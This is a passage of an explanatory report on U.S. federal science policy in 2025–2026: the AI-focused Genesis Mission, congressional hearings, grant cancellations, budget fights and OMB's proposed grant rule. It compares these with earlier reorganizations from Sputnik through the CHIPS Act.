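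Eos notes that Kratsios's recommendations largely match advice from outside the administration. In June, as president of the National Academy of Sciences, Marcia McNutt urged scientists to understand industry's needs better and use AI to make research more efficient.

### The July 22 hearing

Kratsios defended his plans before the House Science Committee on the day the White House announced the $5 billion. The hearing's formal subject was the administration's budget request for 2027, according to the committee's charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). But he had published his report the evening before. Kuo (2026) reports in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* that April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, complained that members had no time to review it and prepare questions.

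Republicans mostly welcomed his approach. The chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin* that a golden age "is not measured by how much government spends" but by results. Kuo reports that Rich McCormick of Georgia wanted stronger links between universities and industry. Babin also suggested that NSF's review process is biased because professors lean liberal, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). That suggestion goes well beyond the case for Genesis because it concerns who should judge research in every field.

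Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, told Kratsios that "government is not VC" (venture capital). She argued in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (2026) that Silicon Valley could not exist without government-funded fundamental research. But when Kratsios said only the government could organize certain large projects, she replied that Democrats supported some of them, including work on quantum technology and fusion. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, worried about who would advise on such projects. The administration was replacing the specialized advisory committees of DOE's Office of Science with a single committee, and he thought it might have only one expert in a field like fusion.

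The sharpest argument was about NSF's money. Lofgren asked where the nearly $1 billion reportedly taken back from NSF's research divisions had gone, and whether any of it was part of the $5 billion for Genesis. Kratsios said he was "not familiar with those details" and referred her to NSF. He had already told the committee that NSF was contributing to the mission, but his answer left open whether that contribution came from money Congress had meant for other research.

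George Whitesides, another California Democrat, said NSF had made 55 percent fewer grants than in 2024, while the total amount awarded had fallen by 30 percent. The average grant had therefore grown by more than half, on those figures. Whitesides said that fewer, bigger grants hurt young scientists and small laboratories, which Kratsios says he wants to help. Kratsios replied that the administration was checking that awards matched its priorities, and that he would like to see the numbers rise.

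Whitesides also asked whether anyone at OSTP was involved in approving NSF grants. Kratsios said nobody there worked on individual grants. When Whitesides asked about groups of grants, Kratsios said he didn't know what that meant.

Two days later, *Nature* reported that NSF was moving $300 million from mathematics and the physical sciences to an OSTP-led program called Grand Research Challenges. In August, Lofgren and Whitesides wrote to Kratsios and accused him of apparently misleading the committee. The exchanges quoted at length in their letter (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money*, 2026) show that Kratsios gave narrow answers, but not that he lied. If *Nature*'s report is right, OSTP was helping to set goals for NSF, which Congress created mainly to support basic research. That would be a bigger departure from the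 postwar system than DOE setting goals for its own laboratories.

Lofgren and Whitesides asked for a briefing but admitted that, as minority members, they could not compel Kratsios to testify. That may soon change, since Lofgren is expected to lead the committee in the next Congress, according to FedScoop's November article *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).

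## Do budget cuts and new grant rules amount to a bigger change?

The Trump administration's other science policies have affected far more research projects than the Genesis Mission has. Since January 2025, agencies have canceled or frozen thousands of grants and lost thousands of staff. The White House has twice asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, and Trump has ordered agencies to give political appointees the final say over grants. Congress and the courts have stopped or reversed much of this. In early December 2026, NSF still had nearly all of its budget, the caps on indirect costs were not in effect, and OMB had not finalized the most far-reaching grant rule.

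### Thousands of canceled grants

Agencies used to end research grants early only in rare cases, such as fraud. In early 2025, NIH and NSF began ending grants in bulk, many of them on subjects such as diversity, gender identity and misinformation. Federal grant guidance lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and officials argued that the priorities had changed. *Nature* counted more than 7,800 research grants that the administration had terminated or frozen by January 2026, about 5,800 at NIH and 2,000 at NSF. Across grants of all kinds, the total runs to billions of dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

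The administration also cut off grants to whole universities. Harvard lost about $2.2 billion. A federal judge ruled that cut illegal in September 2025, and the administration appealed. AIP's *The Week of Nov 10, 2025* (2025) reported that Cornell made a deal that restored its grants, after officials had said they would freeze more than $1 billion. The government wanted nearly $1.2 billion from the University of California, Los Angeles, to restore its grants. A judge temporarily barred the government from fining the University of California or cutting its funding, and found that the pressure violated the First Amendment, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (2025).

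Scientists have had more trouble getting individual grants back since the Supreme Court intervened. In June 2025, a district judge in Boston ruled that NIH had broken the law by canceling hundreds of grants. In August, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying those grants, worth about $783 million, while the case continued. The majority thought researchers seeking their money should probably go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. That court can award damages but generally can't order an agency to restart a project, so a scientist could win damages after her laboratory has already closed.

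Judges have kept ruling against the government in other cases. In June 2026, a judge found that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had illegally cut Environmental Protection Agency grants, and in July he ordered the agency to administer them through September, AIP reported. But *Science* reported the same month that NIH was again terminating grants.

DOE also canceled 223 energy projects in October 2025. It estimated the savings at about $7.5 billion, more than all agencies together later pledged to Genesis. Most of those projects would have built or demonstrated energy technology rather than done basic research, so they shouldn't be counted with the NIH and NSF grants.

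### What Congress did with the budget requests

For fiscal 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF by 57 percent and NASA's science budget by about 47 percent. Congress cut them by roughly 3 percent and 1 percent, in a bill that passed the House 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, according to Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump's Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research*. *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts* (Mervis, 2026) reported that NSF's research account stayed level at $7.18 billion, so the agency's small cut came from elsewhere in its budget. Trump also requested a cut of about 40 percent for NIH, but Congress increased its budget slightly, to about $48.7 billion.

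The administration tried again in April 2026, proposing similar cuts for fiscal 2027. The House and Senate committees have both drafted much larger budgets, but they disagree with each other. The table shows changes from the year before.

| | NSF | NASA science |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 request | −57% | −47% |
| 2026 law | −3%, to $8.75 billion | −1% |
| 2027 request | −55%, to $3.96 billion | −42% |
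| 2027 House draft | −20%, to $7 billion | −17% |
| 2027 Senate draft | +1%, to $8.83 billion | Modest increase |

The 2027 figures for NSF come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. Those for NASA come from Eos and from *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

Last year's negotiations suggest that NSF's 2027 budget may end up much closer to the Senate's number than to the House's. The House had proposed $7 billion for 2026 as well, and the Senate $9 billion, according to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway December 1 2025* (2025). The final budget was $8.75 billion. If the two chambers compromise in the same proportion again, NSF will get about $8.6 billion for 2027. The Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate drafts also keep most other civilian research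 accounts close to their 2026 levels.

None of this is law yet. On December 8, the House Appropriations Committee released a new stopgap bill (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). It includes full-year budgets only for Congress, military construction and veterans, so the science agencies would have to keep waiting for theirs.

### Money that agencies were slow to spend

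A budget does little for scientists if the agency doesn't award the grants. By mid-April 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year, NSF had made 613 awards, about 20 percent of the usual number by that date, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026), citing a count by the group Grant Witness. That implies a usual number of about 3,000 and a shortfall of roughly 2,400 grants, more than eight times the number of Genesis projects DOE named in July.

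Many of those grants were only delayed. If Representative Whitesides was right that NSF had made 55 percent fewer awards than in 2024, the gap had narrowed by July. But when a grant is several months late, a laboratory can still lose a student or technician whose salary depends on it.

Part of the delay came from OMB, which was unusually slow to release money to NSF and NIH, according to APS News (2026), citing *Nature*. Democrats accused OMB of withholding research funds at a hearing on June 30, according to COSSA's *House Appropriations Committee holds OMB Oversight Hearing*. A 1974 law bars a president from simply refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated, a practice called impoundment. If he wants to cancel the money, he is supposed to ask Congress to rescind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026) described an ongoing "impoundment"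 fight between the White House and Congress.

### The attempt to cap indirect costs

In February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay every university a flat 15 percent for indirect costs instead of the rate each had negotiated. A university with a 50 percent rate would receive $90,000 on top of a $600,000 project, down from $300,000. NIH expected to save more than $4 billion a year. The yearly savings from this one NIH policy would have nearly equaled all the Genesis pledges combined.

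A federal judge blocked the cap before it could have much effect, and an appeals court agreed with her in January 2026. DOE and NSF tried caps too. AIP reported that Congress then barred those two agencies, along with NASA and the Commerce Department, from changing their rates and told them to use the rates negotiated for fiscal 2024. The Senate's drafts for 2027 would keep the 2024 rates.

The administration is still trying to limit indirect costs. OMB director Russell Vought told the House at the June hearing that they were something "we're trying to restrict as much as we possibly can", according to *Democrats Attack Proposed Grantmaking Changes at House Hearing* (Zhang, 2026). Trump's August 2025 order on grants also directs agencies to prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates when proposals are otherwise equal, which pressures universities to lower their rates without formally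 changing them.

### Staff and the National Science Board

*Nature* estimated that agencies that oversee research had lost about 25,000 scientists and other staff by January 2026. Some were fired, and many others accepted offers to resign or retire. Congress reversed a recent round of layoffs in November 2025 and barred new ones until the end of January, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but this didn't bring back people who had left earlier. Staff losses are harder to undo than budget cuts, because an experienced program officer who has taken another job may not come back.

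The administration also dismissed the entire National Science Board, which has shared in NSF's decisions since the compromise of 1950. The board exists by law, so the president can dismiss its members but can't abolish it, although Eos calls the dismissals a "dissolution". Senators seem to expect the board to continue. They keep its budget at $5 million in their draft and express alarm at the dismissals. NSF also had no director in July, and AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the agency's leadership had been "thrown into doubt".

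### Gold Standard Science

Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science" in May 2025. It lists nine qualities that federally funded science should have. For example, research should be reproducible, transparent and open about its errors and uncertainty. Scientists should also state hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong, treat negative results as useful and submit to unbiased peer review. Few scientists would disagree with the list, and many of its ideas come from scientists who want to reform research.

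Critics object mostly to the enforcement. Each agency head must put a senior appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so a political official could decide that a study an administration dislikes isn't transparent or certain enough. The order also told agencies to undo changes the Biden administration made to their scientific integrity policies, which are meant to protect researchers from political interference.

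The order is in force, but its effect on ordinary grants is hard to see so far. It could matter more combined with the grant rules. Cobb reported that Kratsios, when asked about OMB's proposed rule in July, described how OSTP encourages agencies to build the Gold Standard principles into their grantmaking.

### Who has the last word on a grant?

Peer review was already advisory before 2025, but Trump changed which officials make the final decision and on what grounds. His order of August 7, 2025, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", covers discretionary awards, which are grants where an agency chooses the winners instead of following a formula set by Congress. A senior appointee at each agency must review these awards and may not routinely defer to the recommendations of others. Awards must advance the president's priorities where applicable. Agencies must also write grant terms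 that let them end an award for their own convenience.

On May 29, 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rule to put much of this into regulation. As the Congressional Research Service summarizes it, the rule would:

- require appointees to review applications before an agency makes an award, and to check that each one will "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable
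- require agencies to align the goals of their grant programs with the administration's policies
- let an agency suspend or end a grant whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest
- apply OMB's future changes to all participating agencies automatically.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in September that the rule would require appointees to use their own judgment and not defer to peer review. The rule would also stop scientists from using grants to pay publishing costs, restrict their work with foreign partners, and ban fixed-amount awards.

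Suppose reviewers rank a chemist's proposal to study a new catalyst first in its group. Before August 2025, career officials would probably have approved it. Under the proposed rule, an appointee would also have to decide whether the study demonstrably advances the president's priorities, which is hard to judge when nobody can predict the results. If a new president with different priorities took office in the second year of the grant, the agency could end it.

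A regulation would be harder to undo than an order. The next president could revoke Trump's order in a day, but to replace the regulation would have to propose a new rule, take public comments and respond to them. Congress could also override the regulation by passing a law.

### Objections, and Vought's answers

OMB had received 496,769 comments on the rule when the comment period closed in July, according to *Federal Agency Developments* from the University of Washington, which asked OMB to withdraw the rule. Kovac (2026), in *Scientists overwhelmingly against rule change*, reported that Nobel laureates were among the opponents. Scientists didn't write all the comments, since the rule also covers grants to cities, hospitals and charities. Two governors and the attorneys general of 22 states argued that the rule would severely harm their states (State attorneys general, 2026).

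Physicists are especially worried about the limits on foreign partners. In *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, Song (2026) interviewed a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson at a European laboratory. The physicist thinks the rule would have stifled that work.

In the House, critics mainly objected to how much power the rule would give appointees. Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, said there was "no telling on any given day what the president's priorities may be". Vought answered that agency heads should be able to align grants with the president's goals because the whole country elected him, and that the same would be true of later presidents. McLean (2026) reports in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* that officials also say the rule is needed for transparency and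 to prevent waste. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, agreed that the rule would protect taxpayers' money.

Vought has a point about accountability, and Truman made a similar one in 1947. But voters also elect Congress, which appropriates money for particular purposes. A president can already set priorities through budget requests and the choice of programs, without having an appointee judge each proposal. OMB's rule would also make Kratsios's distinction between setting priorities and doing the research less clear.

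DeLauro also accused OMB of already running political reviews that had caused "massive delays" at NSF and NIH. Vought denied that OMB has, or plans, a formal review of every funding opportunity. He confirmed that OMB is working on AI tools to give it a broader view of the government. He said agencies would use the tools with OMB, but their own officials would still decide on grants.

### The rule is not final

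OMB wanted the rule to take effect on October 1, but Congress froze it until December through a stopgap budget that Trump signed in early September, according to the newsletter *September 4th 2026* (2026). A new stopgap bill would extend the freeze. Zhang (2026) reported on December 8, in *Stopgap Funding Bill Would Extend Block on Grantmaking Rule*, that both chambers had signaled opposition to the rule but had not yet settled on a funding deal.

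These freezes are temporary. The Stand Up for Science Foundation points out that the Senate's full-year drafts neither repeal nor pause the rule. If the block lapses and OMB finalizes the rule, opponents will probably sue, as they were already threatening to do in July, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

Freezing the rule also doesn't cancel the August 2025 order. Vought said in June that he had not told agencies to follow the rule early, and that they were trying to comply with the order. In practice, following the order may differ little from following the rule. AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF proposed changing its own grant policies to match the rule, including the terms for ending grants, and that NASA did much the same. Wendy Wagner, a science policy specialist at the University of Texas, argues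 that the administration has already positioned itself to have "political control over pretty much all issues related to science", according to e-mc2.gr's *US science in 2026*. Her claim is too strong for research funded by companies and foundations, but it describes the aim of the grant order fairly well.

### How the numbers compare with Genesis

| Measure | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
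|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion pledged, 297 DOE projects | Under way |
| Terminated or frozen grants | More than 7,800 by January 2026 | Some restored, lawsuits continuing |
| NIH's cap on indirect costs | More than $4 billion a year | Blocked |
| Requested NSF cut for 2027 | $4.8 billion | Smaller cut in the House draft, none in the Senate's |
| OMB's grant rule | More than $1 trillion a year in awards | Frozen, not final |

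The $1 trillion figure comes from a letter by House Democrats, who called the rule the "most sweeping and destructive transformation" of federal grants in modern history. Most of that money does not fund science. But the rule would apply to nearly every federal research grant to a university, while the Genesis pledges equal only a small fraction of one year's research spending.

The number of canceled grants is about 26 times the number of Genesis projects. The comparison is rough, because a canceled grant may have had only a few months left and the courts have restored many of them. But even if three-quarters of the grants had been restored, the remaining cancellations would still outnumber the Genesis projects by more than six to one.

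The budget requests would have been a much larger change than Genesis if Congress had accepted them. Trump's proposed 2027 cut to NSF is almost as big as the entire Genesis pledge, and it would apply to one agency in one year. The House's smaller cut of $1.75 billion is about six times what DOE offered in its first call for Genesis proposals.

### One program or several?

Some critics see the budget cuts, the new grant rules and Genesis as a single effort to weaken independent science, with Genesis as the appealing part. The 2027 budget request is the best evidence for that view. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the administration wanted to shrink NSF to less than half its size, focus the rest on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission, and close the directorate that funds the social sciences. Some of the same officials are also involved in these policies, as Vought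 is responsible for the grant rule and signed the FY 2028 memo with Kratsios.

There are good reasons to treat the Genesis Mission and these other measures as separate policies, though. NIH was canceling grants about nine months before Trump created the mission, which does not depend legally on the cancellations, the caps or the rule. If a court struck down the rule, DOE could continue all of its projects. Congress has mostly refused the budget cuts and has frozen the rule, but it has been willing to consider several hundred million dollars for DOE's Genesis work in 2027.

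Some of these policies conflict. Kratsios wants longer grants, while OMB wants to let agencies end any grant when it suits them. He complains about paperwork, but the rule would add another review. He favors paying teams when they reach milestones, but the rule would ban fixed-amount awards, which work in a similar way. DOE has a $1 billion Genesis partnership with Japan, while OMB wants to restrict research with foreigners. A single, carefully planned program would probably contain fewer contradictions.

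The two are most closely connected through money, and Congress has so far limited that connection by refusing to cut NSF as much as Trump asked. Officials may still be able to shift funds within the agency, as *Nature* reported NSF was doing with $300 million for an OSTP-led program. The House draft for 2027 would give them more room to do so. It does not mention the plan to close the social science directorate, which the Senate explicitly rejects.

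## How does it compare with earlier reorganizations of federal science?

Several changes since 1950 moved far more money than the Genesis Mission has, and some created agencies that still exist. Genesis looks larger if you count the laboratories, staff and data it draws on, but the government already had nearly all of those. It also has a weaker legal footing than most earlier changes, because Congress has not passed a law establishing it.

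NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics publishes federal spending on research and development (R&D) for every year from 1953 to 2023 in *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The figures are in 2017 dollars, so they can be compared across decades. One 2017 dollar was worth about $1.25 in 2024.

### Sputnik and the new agencies of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year, the U.S. government had created two new agencies and a large education program.

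The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in February 1958 with an internal directive, and Congress authorized its work within days. Congress created NASA by statute that July. NASA absorbed an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and three main laboratories. In September, President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

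Federal R&D spending rose 43 percent between 1957 and 1961, from $42.3 billion to $60.6 billion in 2017 dollars. Sputnik doesn't explain all of that increase, because spending had already grown by 21 percent in 1957, and the satellite was launched only in the last three months of that year.

Another official series makes the jump look much bigger. *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, a table in the fiscal 2007 budget, shows R&D spending doubling from $3.2 billion in 1958 to $6.4 billion in 1959. About nine-tenths of the increase is in defense. The statistics center's figures rise by only 17 percent that year before adjusting for inflation, so the budget office probably changed what it counted as defense research.

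NASA and ARPA have lasted, and the student loans continued under another name until 2017. But the biggest effect on ordinary science was at universities, where federal spending on research grew more than fivefold between 1957 and 1968, from $1.6 billion to $8.7 billion in 2017 dollars. The university grants that Bush had argued for in 1945 became a large system only after Sputnik.

### Apollo and the peak of the mid-1960s

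Congress agreed to fund the Apollo program in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts Apollo's total cost at about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, or roughly $111 billion in 2017 dollars. In the peak year, fiscal 1966, Apollo cost about $17.6 billion in 2017 dollars, which was 2.2 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The $5 billion that agencies have pledged to Genesis would be less than 0.02 percent of GDP, even if they spent it all in one year.

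NASA as a whole grew even faster. Its predecessor spent $72 million on R&D in fiscal 1958, and NASA spent nearly $5.3 billion in fiscal 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. More than a third of all federal R&D money went to NASA that year.

Federal R&D spending peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63 percent by 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). The government spends more on R&D than it did in 1964, even after inflation, but the economy and corporate research have grown much faster. The government's share of the country's R&D funding fell from 67 percent in 1964 to about 19 percent in 2024, the center found. Returning to the 1964 share of GDP would take more than $350 billion in extra federal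 spending every year.

The Apollo funding increase was temporary, and by 1973 NASA's R&D spending had fallen by more than half after inflation. The government also came to rely less on companies, though more gradually. Businesses carried out 56 percent of federally funded R&D in 1966 and 19 percent in 2023, while universities' share rose from 9 percent to 31 percent. This is one of the largest changes since World War II in who does federal research, and no single law or president caused it.

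### How an oil crisis produced DOE

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 led Congress to reorganize the government's energy research twice. Before the embargo, most of this research was on nuclear power, under the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the commission. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over its laboratories and weapons work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over power plant licensing. In 1977 another law merged the research administration with about 50 other energy offices and programs to form DOE.

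Federal spending on energy R&D rose from $2.1 billion in fiscal 1974 to $9.2 billion in fiscal 1979, in 2017 dollars. Its share of all federal R&D went from 3 percent to 13 percent. Then oil prices fell, and by 1988 spending was down to about $4.2 billion. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported fuel plants that companies considered too risky, closed in 1986. DOE survived, even though President Reagan had wanted to abolish it.

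Genesis has more in common with the energy programs of the 1970s than with Apollo. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and that the government was the customer for the bomb and the spacecraft. The energy programs had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and they succeeded only if companies wanted to buy the results. Genesis has 33 challenges, and companies would have to buy or build many of its products, such as reactors and magnets. The energy programs have a much worse reputation than Apollo.

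### Bayh-Dole, a reform that cost almost nothing

Before 1980, federal agencies had different rules on patents, and the government often kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they made with federal money. Reagan extended much the same policy to larger companies in 1983 through a presidential memorandum, which did not need Congress's approval.

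The Bayh-Dole Act created no agency and moved almost no money, so it would rank low among reforms judged only by budget. But it gave universities a strong reason to open licensing offices and work with companies. American universities received fewer than 400 patents in 1980 and now receive several thousand a year. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since university patenting was already rising in the 1970s and the new biotechnology industry gave scientists more to patent. The act is still in force after 46 years.

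### Doubling NIH's budget

Congress doubled NIH's budget between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2003 through ordinary annual spending laws, without reorganizing the agency. The budget rose from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion, growing 14 to 16 percent a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. Adjusted for general inflation, the annual budget grew 81 percent, or about $16 billion in 2017 dollars. NIH's share of federal R&D spending rose from 16 percent in 1998 to 22 percent in 2002.

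NIH kept most of this money, but its budget did not keep up with the rising price of biomedical research. The 2026 edition of the same work, the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), shows that NIH's purchasing power fell fairly steadily for more than a decade after 2003 and in fiscal 2026 was still 10.3 percent below its peak.

The sudden stop was hard on scientists. Universities had hired people and built laboratories expecting more growth, and they all applied for grants at once. NIH funded about 30 percent of research project applications in 2003 but only about 20 percent in 2006. Genesis could cause a smaller version of this problem if DOE pays hundreds of teams to start projects and Congress then provides too little money to continue the good ones.

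### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry. Most of that was for factories, but about $11 billion was for research programs at the Commerce Department. In the same act, Congress wrote NSF's new technology directorate into law. NSF had opened it five months earlier on its own authority, to support work closer to commercial use than most of its grants.

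The "Science" half of the act mostly authorized spending, which sets a target but doesn't provide the money. Congress authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, including about $17.8 billion for fiscal 2026, but NSF got only $8.75 billion that year. That one-year shortfall is larger than all the Genesis pledges. The technology directorate was still operating in 2026, even though NSF's funding was far below the target.

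### The changes side by side

| Change | How it was made | Added money per year (2017 dollars) | Share of federal R&D | What it left behind | Who chooses or does research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to Sputnik, 1957–61 | Laws and a Defense Department directive | $18 billion | 30% | NASA and ARPA | ARPA managers choose projects; universities do more |
| Apollo, at its 1966 peak | Annual spending laws | $18 billion | 21% | NASA's space centers | Companies did much of the work |
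| Energy reorganization, 1974–79 | Two laws | $7 billion | 9% | DOE | Little change |
| Bayh-Dole Act, 1980 | Law | Almost none | 0% | University licensing offices | Little change, but universities can own inventions |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | Annual spending laws | $16 billion | 14% | A larger NIH | Little change |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Law | $2 billion | 1% | NSF's technology directorate | More work with companies |
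| Genesis Mission, 2025–26 | Executive order | Up to $2 billion, much of it not new | 1% | Nothing in law yet | Agencies choose the challenges; mixed teams do the work |

The share is the added money divided by all federal R&D in the final year of the period, except for Genesis, where the latest available total is for 2024. The dollar figures come from these calculations:

- **Sputnik:** all federal R&D in 1961 minus the 1957 total. This is generous, because it includes increases that had other causes.
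- **Apollo:** the program's $3.0 billion cost in fiscal 1966, adjusted for inflation.
- **Energy:** federal spending on energy R&D in fiscal 1979 minus the fiscal 1974 amount.
- **Bayh-Dole:** the act included no research budget.
- **NIH:** the fiscal 2003 budget minus the fiscal 1998 budget.
- **CHIPS:** the Commerce Department's $11 billion for research, spread over five years. The factory subsidies and NSF's unfunded targets are not included.
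- **Genesis:** the $5 billion in pledges, spread over two years because the Defense Department and NIH, which made the largest known pledges, counted fiscal 2026 and 2027.

The research money totals for Genesis and the CHIPS Act are about equal, but the comparison overstates Genesis because its total includes NIH grants that would have existed anyway. Congress appropriated the CHIPS money for new programs. Genesis changes who chooses and performs research more than the energy reorganization or the NIH doubling did. But in 1958 ARPA had already given officials more power to choose projects, and it still does so with a larger budget than DOE has for Genesis.

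### Is it the largest "marshaling" since Apollo?

Kratsios worded his Apollo comparison in two ways on the day of the launch. He spoke to reporters of marshaling "federal scientific resources", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that he referred to the government's "scientific apparatus" on Fox News.

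The claim that the Genesis Mission is the biggest overhaul of U.S. federal science in 80 years was made early. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) noted that the order directed only the Department of Energy to take specific actions. The White House announced other agencies' pledges eight months later.

If "resources" means new money, Kratsios is wrong by a wide margin. The NIH doubling added about eight times as much per year as the Genesis pledges. Military R&D grew even more under Reagan, from about $37 billion in fiscal 1980 to $70 billion in fiscal 1987, in 2017 dollars. Much of that paid for weapons development rather than science, but Genesis includes weapons design too. In 2009, the economic stimulus law gave NIH alone more than $10 billion on top of its regular budget, the Congressional Research Service reports.

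Total federal R&D funding also grew rapidly during Apollo's early years, whereas the White House was asking Congress to cut that funding when Kratsios made his comparison. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) that Trump's fiscal 2026 request would have reduced the total by $10.7 billion, about twice what agencies later pledged to Genesis.

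The answer is very different if we count what the government already has. DOE's laboratories alone cost about $16 billion a year in 2017 dollars, close to Apollo's peak budget, and that excludes the health records, telescope archives and other data that agencies plan to share. The White House stressed in July that the data and computing power for the mission "already exist" within the government. Kratsios's word "apparatus" fits this count better than "resources" does.

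This method counts everything the mission could use rather than what it does use, so it would include an Argonne physicist who never logs in to the platform. DOE's platform may be very useful, but it connects existing resources rather than adding new ones, much as a shared library catalog makes books easier to find without adding any. Even by this generous count, Apollo involved more people. NASA estimates that about 400,000 worked on it at its peak, ten times the staff of all DOE's laboratories.

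The creation of DOE is also a strong candidate for the biggest overhaul by these measures. It put the laboratories under one department that controls their budgets, while Genesis leaves its participating agencies separate. Coordinating research across many agencies also predates Genesis. About 20 agencies have worked together on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in 2000, and their combined spending on it has typically been between $1 billion and $2 billion a year.

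Kratsios could defend the narrower claim that Genesis may be the most ambitious attempt since Apollo to connect existing federal computers, data and instruments for a common purpose. Most of those connections are still only planned.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

Congress created DOE, NSF and NASA and sets their purposes and budgets. A president can tell agency heads how to use the discretion the law gives them. Trump can therefore order DOE to use its supercomputers on 33 challenges, or encourage NIH to favor AI when it plans new grants.

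The president cannot merge NSF into DOE, spend NIH's appropriation on reactors, or give Kratsios a power that a statute assigns to NSF's director. For much of the period from 1939 to 1984, presidents could send Congress a reorganization plan that took effect unless Congress objected. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency that way in 1970. Congress then let the power expire, so a president who wants to combine science agencies today needs a new law.

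Sokhansanj and Arnold called the cooperation between agencies in the order "more aspirational" and thought it would probably depend on Congress adding or redirecting money. The July pledges suggest the two underestimated what a president can do without Congress. Agency heads usually want to please the president who appointed them, and they have a lot of discretion over which research to emphasize. But their successors will have the same discretion and could drop the mission just as easily.

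Some of the mission's work has a firmer basis. The tax and spending law of July 2025, enacted four months before Trump signed the order, gave DOE $150 million to spend on AI models and scientific data through September 2026.

If the next president revoked the order in January 2029, DOE would still have its laboratories and the supercomputers it had bought, and it could keep using AI in its own research. Existing awards would not end automatically, though DOE might cancel some or run out of money for them. But the shared list of challenges and the instruction to use a common platform would disappear. Agencies could still cooperate voluntarily, but no one would be responsible for making them do so.

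Programs that begin without a law can still last. ARPA started with a directive, and NSF opened its technology directorate before Congress authorized it. Congress gave both a legal basis within months, but Genesis has gone more than a year without one.

### Would a bill make it permanent?

Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the GENESIS Act on December 2, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he described it as a way to "codify" the mission. The bill would give the executive order the force of law, regardless of any other law or order, according to PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act*. It went to the House Science Committee. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*, lists two cosponsors, both Republicans, and no action after the introduction.

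The bill would prevent a later president from ending the mission without Congress. It would do little to fund the mission, because the order provides no money. NSF's experience with the CHIPS Act suggests that even specific dollar targets in a law don't guarantee funding.

Copying an executive order into law is also an awkward way to design a program. The order's first-year deadlines have all passed. Its instructions to other agencies are subject to those agencies' existing missions and legal limits, so making the instructions law might not strengthen them much. A more useful statute would specify which agency pays for the platform, who can use it, and what companies owe the public in return for access to government data.

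Kennedy's bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. He or someone else could reintroduce it, but Lofgren will probably lead the committee by then. A law limited to fusion and quantum technology, which she supports, might have a better chance than one that adopts all of Trump's order.

Congress could also keep the mission going without codifying it, by funding it every year. The doubling of NIH's budget worked this way. Wilkinson reported that Gil went to Capitol Hill straight after their November interview to make the case for more funding. Gil would have to persuade Congress again each year, but annual funding would give him some protection from a hostile president, who would need Congress to agree to cut the money or risk a fight over impoundment.
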